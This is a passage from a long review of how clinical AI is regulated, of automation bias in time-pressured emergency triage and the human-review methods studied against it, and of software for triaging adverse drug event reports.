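The paper received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Patients, health care providers and device companies all took part (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations on the closing date, 19 October (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026). The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight.

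Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because they believe developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Hospitals and medical groups also argued in an earlier FDA consultation that manufacturers should be responsible for monitoring AI devices, according to MedTech Dive.

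The case for holding the company responsible for a triage tool's errors is strongest when decisions are urgent. A company with 100,000 records can discover that its model performs badly on vague complaints, which a nurse with a minute per patient can't do. Holding the nurse responsible for errors that only the company could have found would be unfair and would do little to prevent them.

The developer doesn't control everything that makes an error dangerous. A hospital chooses how many nurses to put on a shift, where to set an alert's threshold and whether to use the tool on patients outside its intended use. If a hospital cuts triage time from four minutes to two because the software seems good, it bears some responsibility for what the nurses then miss.

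Relieving clinicians of liability for the software's mistakes might also make them less inclined to look for any. In Skitka's experiment, the students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, although feeling responsible is not the same as being legally liable. It seems better to hold developers responsible for accuracy, hospitals for working conditions, and clinicians for the checks they had a fair chance to make. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that on 29 October the AMA published its own framework for dividing responsibility.

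The Chamber of Commerce is more concerned with how the FDA would use the grid. It supports the two axes but says that makers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either, and asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also fears that a small change in a product's description could greatly change its obligations, leading companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risks. The vague meaning of "time-critical" already creates that incentive for decision support. The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it, and contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately.

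### Five levels of delegated action

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, November 2026) proposes a scale that divides clinical AI into five levels according to who has the authority to act. The scale would give regulators and hospitals more precise terms for the first axis. The triage examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Name | At the triage desk |
|---|---|---|
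| A0 | Informational support | Shows the patient's earlier visits |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests level 4 |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares an order for a heart tracing, which goes out if the nurse approves |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Orders the tracing itself for patients who meet fixed conditions |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Keeps reassessing everyone in the waiting room and changes their tests and places in the queue |

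The most important boundaries are between A1 and A2, where software goes from advising to preparing an action that is ready to carry out, and between A2 and A3, where it starts to act without a human authorising each case at the time. Liu and Liu assign levels to a specific task and action within a workflow, so one product can have several levels. For example, ContaCT would probably be at A3 for sending alerts, since nobody approves each one, but it has no authority to begin treatment.

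At A2, the human's authorisation must be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so a click alone is not enough. A nurse who approves 40 prepared orders in a row without reading them has authorised each one explicitly, but without being informed. The nurse's department then no longer meets the scale's conditions for A2. Time pressure could therefore move a tool out of A2 even when its software and the department's written policy have not changed.

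The scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu say that others still need to test whether different people classify a system the same way and whether using the scale improves care. They don't treat the higher levels as a goal, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

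Under the EU AI Act, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device rules require this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices and from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists by name. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 August 2028 at the latest for medical devices and 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Under either timetable, AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device does not have to comply with Article 14 as of December 2026.

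US and EU law use the idea of automation bias at different points. The FDA cites it when deciding whether decision support is a device, and then controls over-reliance separately for each type of product. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies the same duty to every high-risk system, however much time the user has. But it also says that oversight should suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so a regulator could reasonably treat time pressure as part of the context.

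Awareness of automation bias is weak protection by itself. The doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite their training, and the pilots who shut down an engine already knew that a fire message alone was not enough. A maker could satisfy the wording about awareness with a training module and an on-screen warning. The duty to let people override the system is harder to meet. If software orders a clot-dissolving drug, an override button is useful only if someone can examine the patient before the drug is given.

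## Which forms of human review work when time is short?

There is little evidence that any form of human review reliably catches software's mistakes when clinicians are in a hurry. Most experiments on remedies involved laypeople, or clinicians who could take as long as they liked, and most of the remedies work by adding time or effort. At a triage desk, the most promising remedy is to have the nurse enter a rating before seeing the software's, since the nurse has to choose one anyway. But people sometimes abandon a correct answer after seeing wrong advice.

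### Trauma decisions against the clock

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues describe one of the few experiments in which clinicians used AI advice against a deadline. The 35 participants, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, listened to accounts of 12 injured children and decided whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each account lasted about a minute and a half, and a countdown gave participants 30 more seconds after it ended. They had no AI help for three of the patients. For another three, an AI display organised the findings as they came in. For the other six, the display also recommended for or against each treatment at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

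The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high when people saw both findings and recommendations as when they had no help. Findings alone improved the odds less, and that improvement could be due to chance. Neither display slowed people down.

It is less clear that the recommendations caused the improvement. Participants settled on many of their answers before a recommendation appeared, and 64 per cent of those answers were right, compared with 55 or 56 per cent at the same stage in the other two conditions. The 64 per cent figure excludes wrong answers that participants later corrected, which raises it, but too few were corrected to explain most of the gap.

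The experiment gives better evidence about advice that arrives after a decision. In 31 cases, a wrong recommendation appeared after the participant had chosen the right answer, and participants changed only two of those answers. In 66 cases, a right recommendation appeared after a wrong answer, and participants corrected 15. Late advice did little harm but often failed to help. In a third of the decisions, participants had moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared.

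Everyone in this experiment had a deadline, so it can't show whether hurry made people keep their first answers. Mastrianni and colleagues cite experiments by Rastogi, Cao and their colleagues in which hurried non-experts tended to stay with whatever came first, whether the AI's prediction or their own answer. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in ambulance services, similarly reports that people rely more on an AI when they have had little time to look at the case beforehand. If clinicians behave the same way, whether they see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement matters most when time is short.

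### Judging before seeing the advice

A person who commits to an answer before seeing an AI's advice has something to compare the advice with. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of judging first on laypeople with no deadline. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. On the third, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, against 37 per cent of those who judged afterwards.

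The advantage disappeared once the first group saw the wrong assessment too. When they had to confirm or change it, only 43 per cent gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34 per cent in the other group. Few people in either group adopted the AI's answer outright (25 of the 150), and 67 chose "medium", which looks more like anchoring. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no lasting benefit.

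Physicians did no better in a trial that Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal at their own pace. The researchers told them that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, then reduced its real accuracy in steps from 90 per cent to zero. In the last block, where every suggestion was wrong, participants who judged the recordings before seeing the AI's advice got 52 per cent of their final answers right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first.

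The first group's unaided answers had not become worse, so these participants were replacing right answers with the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. The last block is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers also mismatched the sounds and pictures.

Doctors resisted bad advice much better in a mock intensive-care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors to choose drug and fluid doses for simulated sepsis patients before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29 per cent of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, which made them easier to recognise than a misclassified heart sound. The doctors were not under time pressure and had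 about seven minutes planned for each patient. They all chose doses before seeing the AI's recommendation, so the study can't show whether deciding first helped.

The best estimate of how much longer clinicians take when they answer before seeing the AI's advice comes from *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's analysis of written cases either before or after answering. The two groups scored 85 and 82 per cent, a difference that chance could explain, while physicians without AI scored 75 per cent. Answering first took 688 seconds per case instead of 631, a difference that chance could also explain. When the researchers excluded participants who had departed from the instructions, the extra time was 92 seconds, which was statistically significant. They planted no errors in the AI's analysis, so the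 trial provides little evidence about resistance to wrong advice.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analysis seemed to draw on the answers the physicians had typed in. A nurse who wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep the first rating out of what the software analyses.

At a triage desk, judging first could add much less time than it did in this trial. If the software withholds its rating until the nurse has entered one, the nurse needs extra time only when the two ratings differ. If they differ for 20 patients in 100 and each difference takes 30 seconds to resolve, the extra work takes ten minutes, compared with 50 minutes for a 30-second check on every patient. This assumes that the nurse would have formed a judgement anyway. A department that bought the software so that nurses could skip this step would lose that time saving.

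### Explanations

An explanation can give a reviewer something to check, or it can just make the advice more convincing. Wysocki and colleagues found signs of both with their tool for advising whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Twenty-three health professionals judged five invented patients using only the tool's score, then five more using the score and an explanation. In each set, the tool wrongly advised sending one patient home. Fifteen participants followed the wrong advice when they saw only the score, and 11 did when they also saw an explanation.

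Decision times also differed when the tool gave explanations. When participants agreed with the tool, their median time was 38 seconds with an explanation and 48 without. When they disagreed, it was 84 seconds with an explanation and 61 without, though this difference could be due to chance. Ideally, explanations would speed up easy decisions and slow down doubtful ones, which would fit this pattern. But the explained cases always came second, so practice may account for the faster agreement, and comparing one wrong recommendation with another gives only weak evidence. Participants also had no time limit.

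In the mock intensive-care ward, eye tracking of 19 doctors showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones. They did not look more at the explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor when a recommendation was unsafe. They seem to have recognised a dangerous dose from their own knowledge. Doctors who lack that knowledge need the explanation most, but may be least able to tell when it is wrong.

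Other studies have mixed results. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, found that explanations improved the performance of 4,302 laypeople who classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports that ten clinicians accepted an AI's predictions and explanations 86 per cent of the time on average, and did so too readily when the AI was wrong. The more experienced clinicians accepted them more often, the opposite of the pattern among radiologists reading mammograms, but ten people are too few to settle the question.

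None of these studies compared how explanations affect hurried and unhurried clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, covers 11 studies in which clinicians' trust broadly matched the AI's competence. Three of them also found over-reliance or a related bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that an explanation can anchor hurried people to the software's view of the problem, so they look only for evidence that fits it.

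A hurried nurse would therefore need an explanation that can be compared with the patient in seconds. A nurse who reads "Normal pulse and blood pressure; skin and pain not assessed" knows to check the patient's skin and ask about pain. A fluent paragraph on why the patient is probably well takes longer to read and may be more persuasive. Sánchez considers it plausible that the confident language of generative AI increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

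### Showing uncertainty or several options

Software can also show how uncertain its predictions are, so that people can focus on doubtful cases. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, tested this with 30 pharmacists, who compared pictures of filled pill bottles with reference images. Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the AI classified the pills' features as matching. The others also saw a chart of the probabilities behind its prediction. The researchers deliberately made 21 per cent of the advice wrong.

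When the AI approved a bottle that held the wrong pills, pharmacists with the chart caught the error 83 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for those without it. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the groups differed by just two errors, 25 versus 23 out of 30. The chart more clearly increased needless rejections. When the AI correctly approved a bottle, pharmacists with the chart accepted it 94 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for those without it, a difference of about 46 rejections in 900 checks.

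The chart usually sped up decisions, so it is a rare remedy that may save time. Repeating a needless check takes a pharmacist little effort and is better for patients than getting the wrong drug. However, the study did not compare hurried and unhurried pharmacists, and comparing two pictures is much simpler than triage. An uncertainty display also reflects only the data the software has. For the woman with the heart attack, the software could have shown high confidence in level 4 because nobody had entered anything about her skin or jaw.

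The FDA favours lists of options over single answers, but these experiments don't show that lists make hurried clinicians more critical. Everett and colleagues tested an AI that listed five possible diagnoses, but they did not compare it with a version that gave only one. The trauma display that showed findings without a recommendation went further than a list, but it did not clearly improve decisions.

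### Training and accountability

Training can happen before a shift, so it need not delay any patient. The hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues suggests that even a short warning can help. Its 93 participants, mostly students, had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten job applicants, using an AI dashboard that wrongly rated three of them. Participants whose instructions warned of possible errors looked more closely at the details behind the ratings. People who checked more generally chose better applicants.

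People may learn more from seeing an aid make errors than from being warned about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier experiments on process control, in which people who had seen an aid fail during training relied on it less afterwards. Triage nurses could work through 20 past cases, including five the software got wrong. Those five should show where this particular tool fails, since general training did not prevent errors among the doctors in Pakistan. If training makes nurses check more, though, the checking still takes time during the shift.

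Evidence on accountability is less consistent. In the hiring experiment, a third group read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasons. They felt more responsible but did not check more. Kupfer and colleagues also cite flight-simulator research in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. A legal notice may be weaker than real responsibility for results. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who faced higher stakes took longer to make diagnoses with AI support, but they trusted the AI about as much as other participants.

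Accountability could make automation bias worse. Some of the trauma clinicians feared legal consequences if they ignored a recommendation, and one surgical trainee expected it to be harder to go against the AI in real time. If a hospital questions nurses only when they override the software, accepting its rating is safer for them. A fairer policy would examine accepted ratings too.

### A second reader

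A second reviewer helps most if the two people make different errors. If a hurried nurse catches 30 per cent of the software's errors, a second nurse who independently catches 30 per cent raises the total to 51 per cent. But if both see the same wrong rating and the second also trusts the first, the gain may be close to zero, and the check takes twice the staff time. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulator experiment in which crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

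Asking for help only in doubtful cases takes less time. In the mock intensive-care ward, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases and senior doctors in 28 per cent. The juniors would have stopped 79 per cent of unsafe recommendations on their own. That figure would rise to 94 per cent if every request for help led a senior doctor to reject the unsafe dose, which the researchers thought likely but did not test. In a real emergency, the senior doctor might not arrive in time.

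The software can also be the second reader. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of pneumothorax (air around a lung). It also warns that alerts may affect junior doctors most, helping them when correct and harming them when wrong. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people decide first, with the AI giving a second opinion and another person or a committee settling disagreements. A triage department could adapt this by sending only the disputed ratings to a senior nurse.

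### Review quality and delay

The table compares the time costs in these experiments and shows how few of the tests put clinicians under a deadline.

| Form of review | Effect on time | Deadline in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | About 17 seconds more per puzzle for laypeople; 57 to 92 seconds more per written case for physicians | Only for laypeople |
| Explanations | 10 seconds less when people agreed, 23 more when they disagreed | No |
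| Showing uncertainty | Usually faster | No |
| Organised findings, with or without a recommendation | No clear change | Yes, for clinicians |
| Warning about errors | More checking | Ten minutes per task, mostly for students |

The figure for puzzles comes from the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people chose medicines for sick aliens, with half a point for a second-best choice. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice first took 39 seconds per alien, and those who answered first took 56. Answering first reduced over-reliance from 56 to 42 per cent, but raised the average score per alien only from 0.72 to 0.75. At those speeds, someone who saw the advice first would treat 92 aliens in an hour and score 66 points, while someone who answered first would treat 64 and score 48.

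A method that improves each decision can produce worse results overall if patients are queueing. A nurse who spends two minutes on each patient sees 30 in an hour. Adding 17 seconds per patient reduces that to about 26, and the other four wait longer.

A department can avoid some of this delay with a fixed rule, such as treating patients as urgent if either the nurse or the software rates them urgent. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, this would find 49 of the 50 urgent patients, four more than the software alone. If the nurse alone would over-triage 95 patients and the two make unrelated errors, the rule would over-triage 266 people instead of the software's 190. That adds 19 false emergencies for each extra urgent patient found. The nurse saves time because the rule settles disagreements, but other patients may wait longer for a bed.

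### What can happen before and after the decision

Hospitals can do some of the reviewing before a patient arrives. They can test the software on their own past patients, choose a threshold that the department has enough staff to handle, and find the groups whose ratings are often wrong. If one in five ratings is wrong for patients with vague complaints, the hospital can hide the rating for those patients or require nurses to ask one extra question and feel the patient's pulse. Nurses then don't have to work out when to doubt the software while other patients are waiting.

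Other checks can happen afterwards. In the heart-sound trial, only six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect such failures, because they can monitor results across many patients. If a tool's error rate rose from 5 to 10 per cent, a nurse who saw 30 ratings in a shift would encounter about three errors instead of one or two, and might recognise none of them. An auditor who compared 500 ratings with patients' later outcomes would find about 50 errors instead of 25.

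Audits should include ratings that nurses accepted and patients for whom no alarm sounded, since reviewing only overrides and alarms would miss most of the harm from over-reliance. A quick audit may also help the patient concerned. A second nurse could re-examine people with low ratings after 20 minutes in the waiting room, or a doctor could call back someone whose abnormal blood test result arrived after they went home.

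Testing the software can't replace a clinician's judgement of the individual patient. It might show that the software misjudges one in five patients with vague complaints, but it can't show whether a woman who feels "just off" is one of them. A review 20 minutes later might still save her, but it would be too late for a patient whose throat is closing. That patient depends on the software being right or a nurse noticing immediately that it is wrong.

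## How is adverse-event triage done, and how well can software do it?

A drug-safety office triages a report by asking a series of questions, from whether it describes an identifiable patient to how soon the regulator must receive it. Software can speed up most of these steps. FDA staff who tried such software on their own reports welcomed a program that finds duplicates but did not trust one that rates whether a drug caused the event. Experts often disagree about causation, so it is hard to train software to judge it or to tell when the software is wrong.

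### One report from receipt to deadline

Suppose a patient's lips swell and throat begins to close ten minutes after a first dose of an antibiotic. Adrenaline reverses the reaction, and the patient spends two nights in hospital. A hospital pharmacist then emails the drug's maker about the reaction. Regulators have relied on reports like this for decades. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by an international group of drug-safety experts, traces the practice to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. The World Health Organization responded in 1968 with a programme for sharing case reports between countries.

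The company first checks that the report is valid. A valid report must have an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect product, according to *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022), a paper by two FDA officials on AI in drug-safety monitoring. The pharmacist's email has all four. If it had said only that "people on the ward" were reacting badly to the drug, the company would have had to ask for details.

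Next, the company looks for duplicates. The patient's daughter may have filled in a form on the company's website, and the hospital may have written to the FDA directly. If the company misses the duplicates, it counts one reaction as three. It can also make the opposite mistake and merge reports about two different patients, so that one case is lost.

The company then decides whether the event was serious. Under US rules, an event is serious if it causes death, threatens life, puts someone in hospital or prolongs a stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. The definition also covers important medical events that may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. This patient's reaction clearly qualifies. A severe event isn't always serious, though, and a violent headache that passes at home may not meet the definition.

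A serious event can still be expected, meaning that the drug's label already lists it, as many antibiotic labels do with severe allergic reactions. An event also counts as unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than anything on the label. Under the FDA's regulation, for example, death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis or raised liver enzymes.

Finally, someone may have to judge whether the drug caused the event. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026), a systematic review, reserves the term "adverse drug reaction" for events that people at least reasonably suspect the drug caused. Reviewers consider the timing, the patient's other drugs and illnesses, and the usual course of the disease under treatment. They also ask whether the event stopped when the patient stopped the drug, and whether it returned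 when the patient restarted it. An onset within ten minutes points to the antibiotic, but less strongly if the patient had received a contrast dye injection for a scan a few minutes earlier.

The answers determine the deadline. The main time limits are in two sections of the US Code of Federal Regulations, 21 CFR 312.32 for trials and 21 CFR 314.80 for marketed drugs.

| Where the event occurred | What the company must report quickly | Limit in calendar days | When the clock starts |
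|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of an investigational drug | An unexpected suspected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening | 7 | When the sponsor first receives the information |
| Trial of an investigational drug | Any other serious and unexpected suspected reaction | 15 | When the sponsor determines that it qualifies |
| Ordinary use of a marketed drug | A serious and unexpected adverse event | 15 | When the company first receives the information |

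In a trial, the sponsor has to report an individual event quickly only if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. For ordinary use of a marketed drug, the company must report a serious and unexpected event whether or not it thinks the drug was the cause.

If the antibiotic's label warns of severe allergic reactions, the pharmacist's report has no 15-day deadline, even though the patient nearly died. The company can include it in a periodic report, which is normally sent quarterly for the first three years after approval and annually after that. If the patient had instead developed a kidney problem that nobody had linked to the drug, and been hospitalized for it, the company would have had 15 days to report it. Unlike a nurse, who ranks patients by the danger they are in, the office gives priority to serious events that the label doesn't mention.

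Under-triage in the office therefore delays a report by weeks or months. If software wrongly marks a serious and unexpected event as expected, and nobody corrects it, the FDA may not receive the report for a year. The seven-day limit in trials leaves the least room for error, because the clock starts before anyone reads the report. The 15-day clock in trials starts only when the sponsor has made its determination, so a report that software ranks too low could sit in the queue for some time first.

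### Which steps need medical judgement?

| Step | Kind of work | A case that is hard to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Mostly sorting | A caller describes a reaction but will not say who had it |
| Duplicates | Mostly sorting | Two reports match except for the patient's age |
| Seriousness | Sorting if the report states the outcome, otherwise judgement | A patient collapsed, recovered and went home |
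| Expectedness | Sorting if the label uses the same term, otherwise judgement | The label lists a rash, and the patient's skin blistered |
| Causation | Judgement | The patient started two new drugs on the same day |
| Deadline | Arithmetic, once the other answers are known | The company can't tell when it first had enough information |

Even sorting reports is difficult when information is missing. According to FDA's *Natural Language Processing Oct 2025 Webinar* (2025), 44 per cent of the reports in the agency's drug database in 2018 lacked the patient's age, up from 22 per cent in 2002. The missing information is sometimes in the report's free-text narrative, and by 2022 the FDA was routinely using software to extract details such as age from these narratives.

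Offices want this kind of help because they have too many reports to read. The FDA's drug database received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026). That is about 5,500 a day, and if each took ten minutes to read, the agency would need more than 900 hours of reading time every day.

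### The duplicate finder and the causation rater

*Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when the FDA offered its safety reviewers several AI tools. These reviewers work on reports after the company's intake staff have handled them. They gather reports about one drug and one type of event, remove duplicates, judge whether the drug caused the event in each case, and use the remaining cases to decide whether the drug may have a problem.

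The duplicate finder compares the structured fields of reports and the clinical details it extracts from their narratives, much as reviewers did by hand with spreadsheets. Reviewers could try it on their own cases for six months. Most said they were likely or very likely to use it and had medium to high confidence in its output. One said it found duplicates they would have missed, though it saved no time on that set of reports. Others called it a good second check on their own work.

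A reviewer can easily verify a suggested duplicate by comparing the two reports side by side. In Lyell and Coiera's terms, the task has low verification complexity, which should make automation bias less likely. But Ball and colleagues report what reviewers thought of the tool, not how often they accepted a false match or missed a duplicate the tool hadn't listed. The reviewers' approval is evidence that the tool was useful, but only indirect evidence that they used it well.

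The same reviewers did not want software to rate causation. They doubted it could do something they found so hard themselves, and it didn't explain its ratings well enough. It also didn't account for knowledge from outside the report, such as what a patient's other drugs are known to do. The reviewers counted it as a flaw when the software relied on features that human reviewers don't use, but this objection is weaker than the others, since a feature that people overlook might be informative.

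The FDA suggested a more modest use, in which the software would only put the reports most likely to show causation first. This would have saved little work, because reviewers still had to assess every report in the series. The software could also have separated reports with enough information for a judgement from those without, but reviewers worried that it would set aside an important report by mistake.

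Ball and Dal Pan explain why that worry is hard to remove. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 reports arrive, of which 600 are useful and 400 contain too little information. With a strict threshold, the software sets aside 150 reports, all of them uninformative, and experts must read the other 850. With a looser threshold, it sets aside 380 and experts read only 620, but 38 of the reports they never see are useful. Checking a random tenth of the rejected reports would find about four of those 38 on average.

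Losing 34 useful reports could matter a great deal if the reaction is rare, though it may not when hundreds of other reports describe the same reaction. Ball and colleagues give the example of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug. Experts attributed a brain infection to it after only a few cases, because the infection almost never occurs otherwise and the drug plausibly weakens the body's defences against it. If software had set aside one or two of those reports, the warning might have come later.

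The FDA also built models to predict which reports would be useful. One was trained on reports that reviewers had included in past case series supporting a change to a drug's label. Ball and colleagues conclude that such models are feasible but don't perform well enough to use without expert review of their predictions.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

To train the causation rater, the FDA asked expert adjudicators to label causation in some reports as certain, probable, possible, unlikely or unassessable. Even after the researchers merged the first three ratings into one category and the last two into another, all three adjudicators agreed on only 61 per cent of the reports.

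That is less agreement than it may seem, since three people who tossed coins would all agree a quarter of the time. It also limits how well any software can appear to perform. With two categories and three adjudicators, at least two must always agree. So in the other 39 per cent of reports, exactly one of the three possible pairs agreed. The average agreement between two adjudicators was therefore:

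0.61 + (0.39 ÷ 3) = 0.74

A program that rated reports exactly as one adjudicator did would match another adjudicator about 74 per cent of the time. That score alone would not show that the program was wrong about the remaining reports, because qualified adjudicators disagree with each other just as often.

Researchers can use the majority verdict as the standard instead. By the same arithmetic, the average adjudicator agreed with the majority on 87 per cent of reports, partly because each had cast one of the votes. The majority can also be wrong. If two adjudicators overlook the contrast dye and the third notices it, a program that also notices the dye will be marked wrong.

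Disputed labels also affect training. Software trained on them learns the habits of whoever wrote them, and it can't learn a consistent rule from two nearly identical reports with different labels. A larger set of labelled reports would average out some of this noise, but Ball and Dal Pan note that only small sets exist for causation, because expert labelling and the removal of details that could identify patients are expensive.

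Researchers can partly check emergency departments' triage ratings against what later happened to the patients, but drug-safety offices can seldom check their judgments this way. A large study may eventually show that an antibiotic doubles the risk of kidney failure, but that would not establish whether it caused kidney failure in a particular 70-year-old who also had diabetes. Some of the uncertainty is easier to reduce. Someone could call the hospital to find out whether the patient had received contrast dye, and experts who disagreed about the original report might then agree.

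Automation bias could make the standard used to test the software worse over time. Suppose reviewers see the software's rating before giving their own, and the company later uses their ratings to retrain and test the software. If the reviewers tend to defer to the software, its measured agreement with experts will rise even if its ratings are no more accurate than before.

### How many serious cases does software miss?

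A company that uses software to triage incoming reports needs to know the software's sensitivity for serious cases, because overall accuracy can be misleading. If 50 of 1,000 reports are serious and unexpected, a program that flags no reports is 95 per cent accurate. A program that finds 48 of the 50 but wrongly flags 150 others is about 85 per cent accurate, yet it is far more useful for protecting patients.

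Researchers often publish an F1 score instead. It combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged reports that the software was right to flag:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

A perfect program scores 1. Ball and Dal Pan collected scores from companies and from the FDA's own research.

| Task | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Finding the sentences that describe the adverse event | 0.36 |
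| Recording the reporter's occupation | up to 0.91 |
| Categorising seriousness | 0.76–0.79 |
| Rating causation, compared with safety staff at the drug company Roche | 0.71 |
| Recognising possible anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after a flu vaccine | 0.76 |
| Identifying reports with enough information to judge causation | above 0.80 |

The lowest score is for picking out the sentences that describe the reaction, for example from three paragraphs a patient has written about a bad week. If the software misses them, the company may not realise that it has received an adverse event report, in which case the later steps never begin.

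The seriousness scores come from a 2020 study and are a poor guide to how many serious cases a program misses. A program with an F1 score of 0.78 for finding serious cases could have a sensitivity as low as 64 per cent, if it never raises a false alarm, or as high as 100 per cent, if about a third of its alarms are false. Out of 1,000 serious cases, the first program would miss about 360 and the second none. A company choosing between them would need to know each program's sensitivity and precision.

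In 2022, Ball and Dal Pan thought that software would need an F1 score close to 1 to work without human review, and that it was unlikely to get there soon. The software they were writing about is now several generations old. Today's language models read free text far better, so the scores in the table probably understate how well software could do the sorting steps. The scores are less likely to understate how well it could judge causation, because better reading doesn't supply facts that the report leaves out.

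Several recent studies have nevertheless focused on causation. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on reports from the FDA's database, using a standard international scale. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from the drug company Novo Nordisk, examined models specialised in medical text. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower task of identifying the drug most likely to be responsible when a patient was taking several.

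The MARCA paper proposes dividing the causation judgement among several AI agents, some of which can look up reference material. It also cites an earlier experiment that raised agreement between language models and human experts from 45 to 72 per cent by adjusting the models' temperature, a setting that controls how much their answers vary at random.

The 72 per cent figure is close to the 74 per cent agreement between two FDA adjudicators, but the comparison is loose because the reports were different and the number of categories may also have differed. Since changing one setting improved agreement by 27 percentage points, a company can't assume that a published result will hold for its own installation, or after the supplier updates the model. None of these figures measures sensitivity for serious cases. A model that agrees with experts on 72 per cent of all reports could do much better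 or much worse on the few that need to reach the FDA within 15 days.

*PSEBench* (2026) comes closer to testing triage itself. It tests how well language models sort patient safety events, which are hospital mishaps that may or may not involve a drug. It draws partly on Minnesota's written policies on 29 kinds of event that hospitals must report. A written rule gives a firmer standard than an opinion about causation, because researchers can build a case that meets the rule, change one detail so that it doesn't, and test whether the model detects the change. Drug-safety researchers could test models' judgments of seriousness and expectedness in a similar way, since both terms have legal definitions.

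Such tests would need many serious cases. Durand (2025), an official at the European Medicines Agency, says in the presentation *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance* that evaluations should reflect realistic conditions and pay special attention to rare events. To be 95 per cent confident that a program misses fewer than one serious case in 100, a company would have to test it on about 300 serious cases and find no misses. If 5 per cent of incoming reports are serious and unexpected, experts would have to label about 6,000 incoming reports to find 300 such cases. A smaller test made up mostly of serious cases could also measure sensitivity, but it would give a poor estimate of how many false alarms staff would face.

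### What the FDA uses on its own reports

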